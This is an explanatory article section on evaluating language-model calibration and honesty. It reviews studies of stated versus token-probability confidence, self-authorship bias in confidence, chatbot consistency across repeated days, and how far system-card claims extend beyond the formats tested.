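They adjusted the token probabilities by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant that gave the lowest calibration error on 1,000 other questions. For GPT-4o it was 4.1, which would turn probabilities of 99% and 1% for two options into about 75% and 25%. In a further check, they also adjusted stated confidence by matching each level to how often answers at that level had been right on the other questions.

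| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, token | ECE, stated and adjusted | ECE, token and adjusted | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In the main comparison, token probabilities have a much lower ECE (0.03 to 0.11) than stated confidence (0.16 to 0.27), but only the token probabilities were adjusted by fitting. Stated confidence had the lower ECE for three of the four models when neither measure was adjusted, and for all four when both were.

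The result is steadier when measured by AUROC. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did for every model, whether or not Kumaran and colleagues adjusted them. GPT-4o's adjusted stated confidence had almost no calibration error, but its AUROC was only 0.55, so it was nearly as uninformative as giving every answer the same confidence.

Stated confidence still helped to predict which questions each model would decline, even after Kumaran and colleagues accounted for token probabilities. Although the words "almost certain" were a poor guide to accuracy, they better indicated whether the model would answer. An evaluator who compared stated confidence only with accuracy would miss this agreement between a model's words and its behaviour, which is part of what an honesty test is meant to measure.

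There is also some evidence that low confidence causes abstention rather than merely accompanying it. Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's internal activity on questions where it was confident and questions where it wasn't, then used the difference to push the model towards high or low confidence. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed strongly towards high confidence. But they defined confidence as the gap between the best answer and the option to abstain, so the difference in activity may include a direct tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer.

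### Confidence in the model's own answers

Evaluators usually ask a model for its confidence just after it has answered. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests whether this matters. The researchers gave six open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and presented each possible answer once as the model's own reply and once as a suggestion from the user, keeping everything else the same.

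The models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own:

| How the evaluator measured confidence | Average increase for "own" answers | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 16 points | 7 to 31 |
| Stated percentage | 18 points | 2 to 35 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 27 points | 3 to 46 |

An increase can be rational if the model really chose the answer, because that choice is some evidence that the answer is right. But here the researchers had inserted the "own" answers, most of which were wrong, so authorship carried no information about which were right.

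Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence. This reduced ECE by 10 to 26 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. However, they asked about all four options for every question, so three-quarters of the answers were false. Almost anything that makes an overconfident model less confident will then improve its calibration, even if its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, if a model gives 80% confidence for every option, its average confidence exceeds its 25% accuracy by 55 points. Lowering every figure to 60% reduces the gap to 35 points.

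The same change could worsen calibration on the answers that users see. The models chose the right option on 58–83% of the questions, so a model that was well calibrated on its chosen answers could become underconfident. A fairer test would measure calibration only on the chosen answers. Without that test, the experiment is good evidence that a model's confidence depends on who appears to have written the answer, but weaker evidence that the proposed remedy makes that confidence more useful.

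### The same question on different days

Evaluators often ask each question once. According to HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), researchers led by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each of more than 700 scientific claims was true. For several claims, it said "true" five times and "false" five times. Its accuracy was about 80%, or 60% after the researchers corrected for guessing. The correction is the same as for multiple choice with two options: (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

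For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested a more natural form of repetition by asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political subjects. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current or stated a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

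*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives some of their errors. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said the chatbots gave right and wrong answers in the same confident tone.

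These changes would matter to anyone who asked only once, but they have several possible causes. The model may have sampled a different answer, a search may have returned different pages, the developer may have updated the chatbot, or the facts may have changed. Asking each question several times on the same day would help separate random variation from the other causes.

Repeating a question also adds less information than asking a new one. Asking 22 questions a day for 70 days produces 1,540 answers from each chatbot. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the formula for claims within a response would make these equivalent to about 43 independent answers. The test is good for checking whether a chatbot's answers are stable, but 22 questions are too few to estimate its general accuracy precisely.

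The way researchers access a model can also affect the verdict. In a separate analysis, Full Fact tested Gemini models through Google's interface for software developers. Google objected that the models were out of date and that most people don't use them this way. It said that Gemini consistently debunked the same claims on its website. Full Fact couldn't tell which version website users would get, so the disagreement is partly about which product the test was meant to describe. An evaluator can settle this by asking the same questions through both routes on the same day.

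### Matching a claim to the format tested

Developers often report honesty results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Suppose a developer writes in a system card that a model "hallucinates half as often", based on a drop in its hallucination rate on short questions from 40% to 20%. This result supports the claim only for short questions asked with the prompt and tools used in the test. The rate could have fallen because the model got better at recognizing what it doesn't know, or because the prompt now invites it to abstain. To apply the claim to biographies or library records, the developer would have to test those as well.

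Readers can check published research in the same way:

| Claim | Formats that support it | Formats it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini is better than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at choosing what to decline | Short questions, with two ways of inviting abstention | Long answers and instructed tasks |
| Models can detect their errors by checking their answers | Multiple-choice science questions, for some models | Free answers |
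| Stated confidence helps to predict abstention | Four-option questions with an option to abstain | Hedges in ordinary prose |
| Models are more confident in their own answers | Inserted answers to multiple-choice questions, with six open models | Answers that the model chose itself |
| Leading chatbots answer over 93% of news questions correctly | Multiple-choice questions on same-day BBC stories | Questions without options |

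A claim can also fail to hold within the format tested. In the news study, average accuracy was 79% on questions from the BBC's Hindi service and 89–91% on those from the other five regional services. The questions came from different stories, so the gap could reflect the language, the difficulty of the questions or both. Translating one set of questions into all the languages would keep the facts fixed.

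Evaluators can't test every format. Six features with two settings each already make 64 combinations, before any rewording or repetition. A practical approach is to start from the format in which people will use the model and change one feature at a time, but this can miss important combinations. In the I-CALM experiments, asking GPT-5 mini for its confidence made it answer more questions when the prompt also rewarded abstention, but it might have little effect without that reward. When two features seem likely to interact, evaluators should test all four combinations of their settings on the same facts.
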